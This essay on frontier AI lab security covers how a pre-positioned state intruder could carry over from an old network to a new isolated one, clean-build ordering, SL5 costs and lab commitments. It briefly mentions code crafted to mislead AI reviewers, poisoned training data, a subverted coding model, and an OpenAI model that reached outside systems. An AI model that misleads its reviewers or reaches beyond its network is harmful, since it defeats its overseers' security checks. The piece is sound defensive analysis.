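### How an old intrusion gets into a new network

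None of these barriers helps much if the company brings something the intruder has compromised into the new network while setting it up. This could happen in at least six ways.

Copied code is the most obvious way for an intruder to get from the old network into the new one. An intruder who has been in the old network for two years may have altered the lab's own programs and read keys stored in the code. If the lab copies the code and leaves the keys unchanged, both the alterations and the keys will work in the new network.

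Build tools can spread one alteration to many programs. Perry and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes a basic software library on the machine that builds a company's programs. The company then has to trace every program built while the altered library was there. If it cannot tell when the change happened, it may have to rebuild large parts of its systems from scratch. This outcome is likely with a pre-positioned intruder, who may have arrived before the logs begin.

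Reusing old accounts or password habits can let an intruder into the new network. Someone who has cracked an employee's old passwords, "password2019" and "password2020", may guess the next one. Linking the new network to the old sign-on system is much worse, because every forged login then works on both networks.

Administrators' machines matter most when the lab first sets up the new network. If an engineer prepares the installation drive on a laptop from the old network, an intruder on that laptop can alter the first software the new network runs.

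If the purchasing staff use the old email system, a state with access to it could learn what hardware the lab is buying, from whom and when it will arrive, and use that information to tamper with a delivery. It might not need to, since the old and new machines may share parts that it has already compromised. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the chips used to manage servers remotely, and they expect that China is already targeting it.

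People also move to the new network, including anyone a foreign service has recruited. The lab may move its AI models too. If an intruder subverted a coding model on the old network, and the lab uses that model to write or review software for the new one, that software may be compromised as well.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance of an intruder in the old network and that, if there is one, each of the six routes independently has a 20 percent chance of carrying the intrusion into the new network. The chance that the new network is compromised is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^6), or about 22 percent. If the lab's precautions reduce each route to 2 percent, the figure falls to about 3 percent. In the earlier example, two independent hunts that found nothing reduced the same 30 percent to 6 percent, so a carelessly built new network can be more likely to be compromised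 than an old one that the lab has searched well.

### A clean start, in order

A lab can block most of these routes by setting up the new network in the right order, with the plans on computers that have never joined the old one:

1. Buy new hardware, starting with the administrators' computers, and have it delivered to the new site. Staff can buy ordinary laptops from a shop, where nobody could know in advance who would get them. AI chips have to come from the maker, so the lab tests a sample to check that their security features work.
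2. Set up a new identity system on the new machines. It has no link to the old sign-on system, and every account, password and key in it is new.
3. Rebuild the software from reviewed source code. Engineers get the operating system and public packages from their makers and compare checksums with copies from elsewhere. They configure the first server by hand and use it to install the others. The lab's own code enters only after review.
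4. Open a one-way route for imports. All later code and data come in through one station, which cannot send anything back to the office. The station accepts source code instead of finished programs, so that the new network builds its own.
5. Separate the administrators. The people who run the new network have no administrative role in the old one, and the office IT department has no access to the new one.

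The lab should bring in or create anything valuable only after the new network is ready. It is safest to train a dangerous model inside that network from the beginning, because an intruder may already have copied or altered a model trained elsewhere.

Step 3 is feasible only if the new network contains little software. A reviewer who checks 200 lines an hour needs 1,000 hours, or about half a working year, to check 200,000 lines. But a leading lab can have billions of lines of code, as Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and one billion would take that reviewer 2,500 working years. AI models can read code far faster, but they may miss some well-hidden backdoors. The lab therefore has a strong reason to leave most of its code behind and rewrite the small part that training needs.

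The sequence cannot remove a recruited employee or a flaw planted in a chip at the factory. It also depends on nobody making exceptions. For example, an engineer who brings in a tool on a drive has skipped steps 3 and 4.

### How the two courses compare

| | Clean and divide the existing network | Build a separate network |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | Depends on finding every foothold, or on barriers the intruder cannot change | Strong, if nothing compromised comes along |
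| Protection of insights | Weak if an intruder remains where researchers work | Good only if the research moves too |
| Cost | Staff time, some new machines and several days offline | Tens of billions of dollars for full SL5 facilities, far less for a small enclave |
| Time | Weeks or months | At least 1.5 to 2 years for SL4, probably longer for SL5 |
| Research speed | A short stoppage, then some lasting restrictions | Lasting delays for anyone who works there |

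The cost of full SL5 facilities is Nevo's estimate. A security expert who works with leading labs told Harris and Harris in 2025 that reaching SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years, with massive investment. The expert thought that going from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres, and several other specialists they interviewed agreed. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs that continue as they are will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

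Harris and Harris base much of their case for a new building on features that are hard to add to a finished one. To stop electronic eavesdropping, for example, builders have to keep ventilation ducts a minimum distance from sensitive equipment and shield whole rooms. Such features are a good reason to build if the lab wants to resist every method a state might use, but a weaker one if its main worry is hackers already in the network. Those hackers persist in machines, accounts and software, all of which the lab can replace without moving.

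A lab could therefore set up a clean network in an existing data centre, which would give it much of the protection against pre-positioned intruders but leave it exposed to eavesdropping. Or it could make the next data centre it already plans to build the clean one, so that the only added cost is the extra security. Harris and Harris accept that if the need becomes obvious only shortly before superintelligence arrives, urgently retrofitting existing sites will be the only option.

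The case for cleaning the existing network is that it helps everyone on it now. A new network doesn't protect the email, personnel files and research left on the old one, and an intruder could steal all three during the years of construction. A single secure site may also be fragile. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key part of a large data centre, and the site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris warn that researchers might then have to work somewhere less secure.

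The main objection to a separate network is the inconvenience, and the draft standard would cause a lot of it. Only people with the highest of the five clearance levels could enter the shielded areas unescorted. Every computer on the research network has to be in one of these areas, so the lab would have to clear most of its researchers to that level or have someone escort them all day.

Researchers would also have to wait for approvals. Someone who now runs four short experiments a day, each based on the last result, would manage only one if each needed overnight review. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit this by allowing quick, unreviewed experiments outside the enclaves, but that helps less with work on the dangerous model itself. Safety researchers could be slowed the most, because they often need to run unusual tests on the newest model or examine large amounts of data from inside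 it.

Harris and Harris agree that security measures slow research and frustrate researchers, and they think falling behind China through excessive caution would be just as bad as falling behind through theft. They recommend investing in tools that make secure work more convenient, and think usable prototypes could be ready within a year. They would also put new sites far from cities, because spies find it harder to hide in remote areas. Some researchers might refuse to move, but the brothers expect many of the best to accept the inconvenience to stay involved.

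### Nevo's pilot facilities

Nevo, the first author of RAND's report on model weights, proposes starting without committing to a huge construction project. The US government would first study what an SL5 data centre requires and whether it could convert any existing government or commercial site into one. It would then fund small pilot facilities that can run models but not train large ones from scratch. Engineers would use them to test security technology and train staff before the government and industry built full-scale sites, which the government would own and companies would help run.

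A lab could also move a model to a pilot facility if it discovers only after training that the model is dangerous. This is the most useful part of the proposal for such a lab, because a small existing site can receive a model much sooner than one that still has to be built. But moving a model does not recover copies that an intruder has already made, so a pilot facility would protect best against thieves who had not reached the model before the move.

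Nevo argues for public money because companies bear only a fraction of the harm if somebody steals or sabotages their models, and because a company that spent heavily on security alone would lose ground to competitors. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise want Washington to treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Nevo adds that having the tools ready does not in itself slow anybody down, because a company can wait to use them until the danger justifies it. This is true of chips and buildings but less true of a clean network, which the lab has to keep clean from the day it is set up, whether or not there is a dangerous model inside.

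### Treating the office network as hostile

A lab can combine the two approaches by building a small, clean network for the weights and assuming that an intruder will always be on the office network. The lab therefore lets nothing on the office network control anything on the clean one, and it puts files from a colleague's computer through the same checks as downloads from the internet.

The main advantage of a separate network is that the lab doesn't have to know whether an intruder is in the existing one. A threat hunt that finds nothing still leaves some doubt, but the lab's plan no longer depends on the result. The lab can also start with a few racks of machines and expand.

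A separate network doesn't protect research until that research moves onto it, so the lab should probably move the team working on its next training methods first. Staff who handle sales, recruitment or public products may never need to move. Most of the NSA's measures are still worthwhile on the existing office network, because an intruder there can still learn whom to recruit and which suppliers to attack.

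A lab that sells access to its best model cannot air-gap every copy of the weights, because some must be on servers that answer customers. Those servers need their own protection, with a higher limit on outgoing data and therefore a greater risk of theft. A lab that won't accept that risk has to sell a weaker model and keep the best one for internal use.

Separation also tends to erode. Perry and colleagues call leaving compromised systems running "a pernicious form of technical debt", meaning a shortcut that creates work later. In their example, a company plans to isolate a compromised database for two weeks. If the job takes six months, people may forget why the database is isolated and reconnect it. They suggest putting visible stickers on such machines and watching for their network addresses on clean networks. In a lab that treats its office as hostile, the separation has to last for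 years, through many changes of staff, and a single connection made for convenience could undo it.

### What the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to resist a top-priority state operation. A company can use a questionnaire modelled on the government's and interview an applicant's references, but it can consult only sources legally open to private firms. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor employees once they are hired.

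They also have not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading labs were born abroad, so a lab that hired only people with a conventional American background would lose much of its talent. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but leaves open whether that gives outsiders any real assurance.

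Screening incoming data is a harder technical problem. Thiergart and colleagues would screen everything an AI model might read, including images, audio and settings files, and they warn that code can contain passages designed to mislead the models that review it. When the screening software flags too much, people may check only a sample. The air gap doesn't help, because the lab itself carries the data across it. Thiergart and colleagues say fully solving the problem will take breakthroughs that may never come.

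Links between sites may also be vulnerable. Traffic on the research network would pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one device would not expose it. But the authors are unsure whether any long-distance connection can withstand attack by a capable state. Former government hackers told Harris and Harris that even private fibre-optic lines between data centres are highly vulnerable. If the hackers are right, a lab may have to keep its most sensitive work at one site.

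The draft already assumes that the enclaves' large transfers will travel on encrypted drives. It also speculates that sites training one model together might exchange updates once a day. If they would normally do so every ten seconds, one exchange would replace 8,640, and nobody knows how well a frontier model would train that way.

Finally, the AI chips that the design calls for may not be available in time. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to help protect their memory, and commercial chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. No current product prevents an attacker from combining several approved operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. Chip makers have to add such protections before manufacturing begins, and designing them takes years. A lab that builds its clean network in 2027 will have to use chips that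 lack some of these protections, so it will depend more on keeping intruders off the servers.

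## What happens to a plan that raises security only when a dangerous model is near?

A lab that strengthens its security only when a dangerous model is near can still protect that model's weights if it trains the whole model on a new, well-isolated network. But it can't undo the earlier theft of its training methods, and its months of preparation give an intruder a chance to get something into the new network. A few cheap measures would greatly reduce that second risk, but the lab has to take them years earlier.

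### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect in July, ties security to what a model can do. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It does not claim that these protections would stop a state. For models that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations alone.

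Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate security. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors with such models have strong protections that Anthropic has not yet matched.

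OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, quotes a passage that extends the second rule to models "forecasted to reach" Critical, so OpenAI can act before the danger exists. The essay supports the principle but criticizes the extra security measures and their timing as vague or missing. It also warns that a company may never evaluate some internal models, such as versions altered for safety research, so a dangerous one might never trigger stronger security.

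OpenAI first applied the Critical rule in 2026. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence from the previous several weeks that its coming model Astra might reach the threshold for hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it. The company therefore had only weeks of warning.

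eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. So at least one company has stopped training to improve its safeguards. It did so after one of its own models had reached outside systems, however, and a network designed to keep a model in may still trust an intruder with an administrator's account.

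Anthropic's policy does not require a company to search for existing intruders before it claims better protection. Neither does the draft SL5 standard, although that draft covers only measures that are slow to implement and is meant to be supplemented with ordinary ones from government standards. RAND asks for frequent compromise assessments from SL3 upwards, so a company that followed SL4 in full would have to search, but one that was "roughly in line" with it might not.

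Anthropic came closer in the non-binding security plans it published in October 2024, which included automated analysis of central logs, sweeps for listening devices, and decoys such as fake model weights. Fake weights are a good trap for a patient intruder because employees have no reason to open them. But these measures are continuous monitoring, and the plans did not require a clean result before bringing in a more dangerous model.

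### What has to happen before the six months

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is very fast. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research could take as long as five years, and guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

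Six months is realistic only if the lab already has the parts that are slow to set up: shielded buildings, a way to vet staff, an inventory of its suppliers, and chips with the right security features. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a lab cannot gain influence over a chip maker's plans retroactively. The lab can then use the six months to install equipment, move people and data, and turn on the controls.

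Anthropic's move to ASL-3 is a modest precedent. It shows that a lab can strengthen its security on a forecast, at least when the measures are far less disruptive than SL5. Anthropic published its plans in October 2024 and activated the protections in May 2025, although many of the measures were already in place when it published. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. The company acted because it expected that an upcoming model might.

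The preparations for SL5 may come too late. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says it is plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". The roadmap aims to complete only "a strong majority" of its main programme of security improvements by 1 July 2027.

Anthropic has also studied how it would work on isolated networks. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company postponed part of this study by four and a half months to speed up its other security work. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on physical security.

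### An invented timeline

Suppose hackers enter a lab's office network in January 2027 and nobody notices. Eighteen months later, in July 2028, the lab decides to activate SL5. The groundwork is ready, so the new network opens in January 2029, and the lab trains its dangerous model there until the end of May.

| Date | What the intruder has by then | What the new controls stop | What they do not stop |
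|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027: entry | One employee's account | Nothing, because they do not exist yet | Everything that follows on the office network |
| July 2028: decision | Eighteen months of training methods, source code, office signing keys and perhaps some current models | Use of the old keys on the new network, if it does not trust them | Use of the stolen methods and models elsewhere |
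| December 2028: end of preparations | The latest methods, and plans for the move if the lab made them on the office network | Altered code, if reviewers find it | Altered code or data that passes review |
| January 2029: activation | Everything above | Theft of new methods, if the research moves too | Recruitment of employees |
| May 2029: model finished | No weights, unless the intruder also got into the new network | Fast copying of the weights, even by an intruder who did get in | Sabotage through imported code or data |

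The stolen methods would still be nearly up to date in May. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, as in the estimate cited earlier, a recipe stolen at the end of December would need about 1.5 times (2^(5/8)) as much computing power as the lab's best. If the lab had moved its research to a clean network at the time of the decision, the stolen recipe would need about 2.6 times (2^(11/8)) as much. A rich state could probably afford either, so to protect its methods the lab would have had to move its research before the hackers arrived.

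### What an intruder can do during those months

An intruder who reads the lab's office email will learn when their access is due to end, because raising security involves buying equipment and reassigning staff. The intruder may then steal as much as possible before that date, as the Cloud Hopper hackers did before planned evictions. Such a rush is easier to detect than years of quiet theft, so the lab should watch outgoing traffic especially closely once it decides to raise security.

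Engineers will also list the code and data to move, and an intruder who finds such a list will know which files to alter.

The vetting questionnaires are another target. Ladish explains that the US government form they are modelled on asks about debts, past relationships and foreign contacts, and that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the agency that held such forms. A lab activating SL5 would collect similar details from its whole staff within months. If it stored them on its office network, the intruder could use them to choose whom to blackmail. The lab can avoid this cheaply by collecting the forms on computers that have never joined that network.

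Vetting may also fall behind schedule. The draft standard allows provisional access with extra controls in the meantime, so some people could be working on the new network before their vetting is finished.

### What a lab cannot add later

Logs are the clearest example. If the lab in the timeline keeps logs for 90 days, its oldest ones at the time of the decision are from April 2028, 15 months after the break-in, and nobody can recreate the earlier ones.

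Keeping the logs would have been cheap. If the lab produces one terabyte of compressed logs a day and archive storage costs $5 per terabyte a month, three years of logs cost about $5,500 a month to store. The logs describe the network in detail, so the lab has to protect them from the intruder. Anthropic aims to have central records of its critical AI development by January 2027 and to search them with AI for security threats. These records will help uncover an old intrusion only if the company keeps them for years.

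The lab also needs records of who wrote each code change, which machine built each program, and where each outside package and dataset came from. Anthropic's 2024 plans would have required such records for software packages. If investigators can date the break-in to January 2027, the lab can start from its code as it was in December 2026 and review only the later changes. In the earlier example, reviewing 200,000 lines took 1,000 hours, so if a quarter of those lines had changed since the break-in, the review would take 250 hours.

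Old copies of the code help only if the intruder could not alter them. The lab could save a copy to a drive every month and lock the drive in a safe. Even then, a package that was malicious before December 2026 would still be in the saved code.

Identities that have never been used on the office network are a more complicated case. A lab can create new accounts and buy new laptops at any time, but a signing key created in 2028 cannot show what the lab's code looked like in 2026. If the lab keeps a key off the office network from the start and uses it to sign each monthly copy of its code, it can later check that nobody has changed the copies.

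A small team with its own accounts, computers and purchasing records may also remain unknown to the intruder. But if the lab appoints that team by office email in July 2028, the intruder learns its members' names immediately.

Other measures can wait. The hardware limit on outgoing data, two-person approval for operations on the weights, and the ban on unsigned programs near the weights only have to work by the time training starts. It is better to create the new network's passwords and keys late, so the intruder has less time to steal them. Buildings, chips and staff vetting can also come later in principle, but a lab that puts them off may wait years for them.

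### When a late build is enough

Someone defending the late plan could point out that the intruder in the timeline never gets the weights. The weights do not exist until 2029, when the office network can no longer reach them, so two years of access to that network would not help. This reply is good but depends on several conditions.

The lab has to do all the training on the new network. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused, normally improves a model that already exists. If the lab brings a half-trained model from its old network, the intruder may already have a copy, along with recent methods for finishing it. Managers will be tempted to start on the old machines anyway, since waiting for the new network could delay them by six months.

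The lab also has to recognise the danger early. In the timeline, it decides to raise security 11 months before the model is finished. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. At that rate they grow almost sevenfold in 11 months (2^(11/4)), so the lab has to act when its best model has about a seventh of the dangerous capability on that measure. If the lab discovers the danger only by testing the finished model, the weights are already on the old network, and the intruder may have copied them.

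The new network must be properly isolated. This requires the clean start described earlier and a limit on outgoing data that nobody in the office can change. Thiergart and colleagues also propose that the lab test whether anyone can get data out. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, in February 2026 Anthropic enforced its limit through its network rather than through the dedicated hardware that SL4 requires.

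If all these conditions hold, a late build can protect the weights from an intruder in the office about as well as an early one, but it does less against sabotage. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that somebody had replaced or altered the model after training. If the intruder had corrupted the training data, however, the lab would have approved the corrupted model, so it would pass the check.
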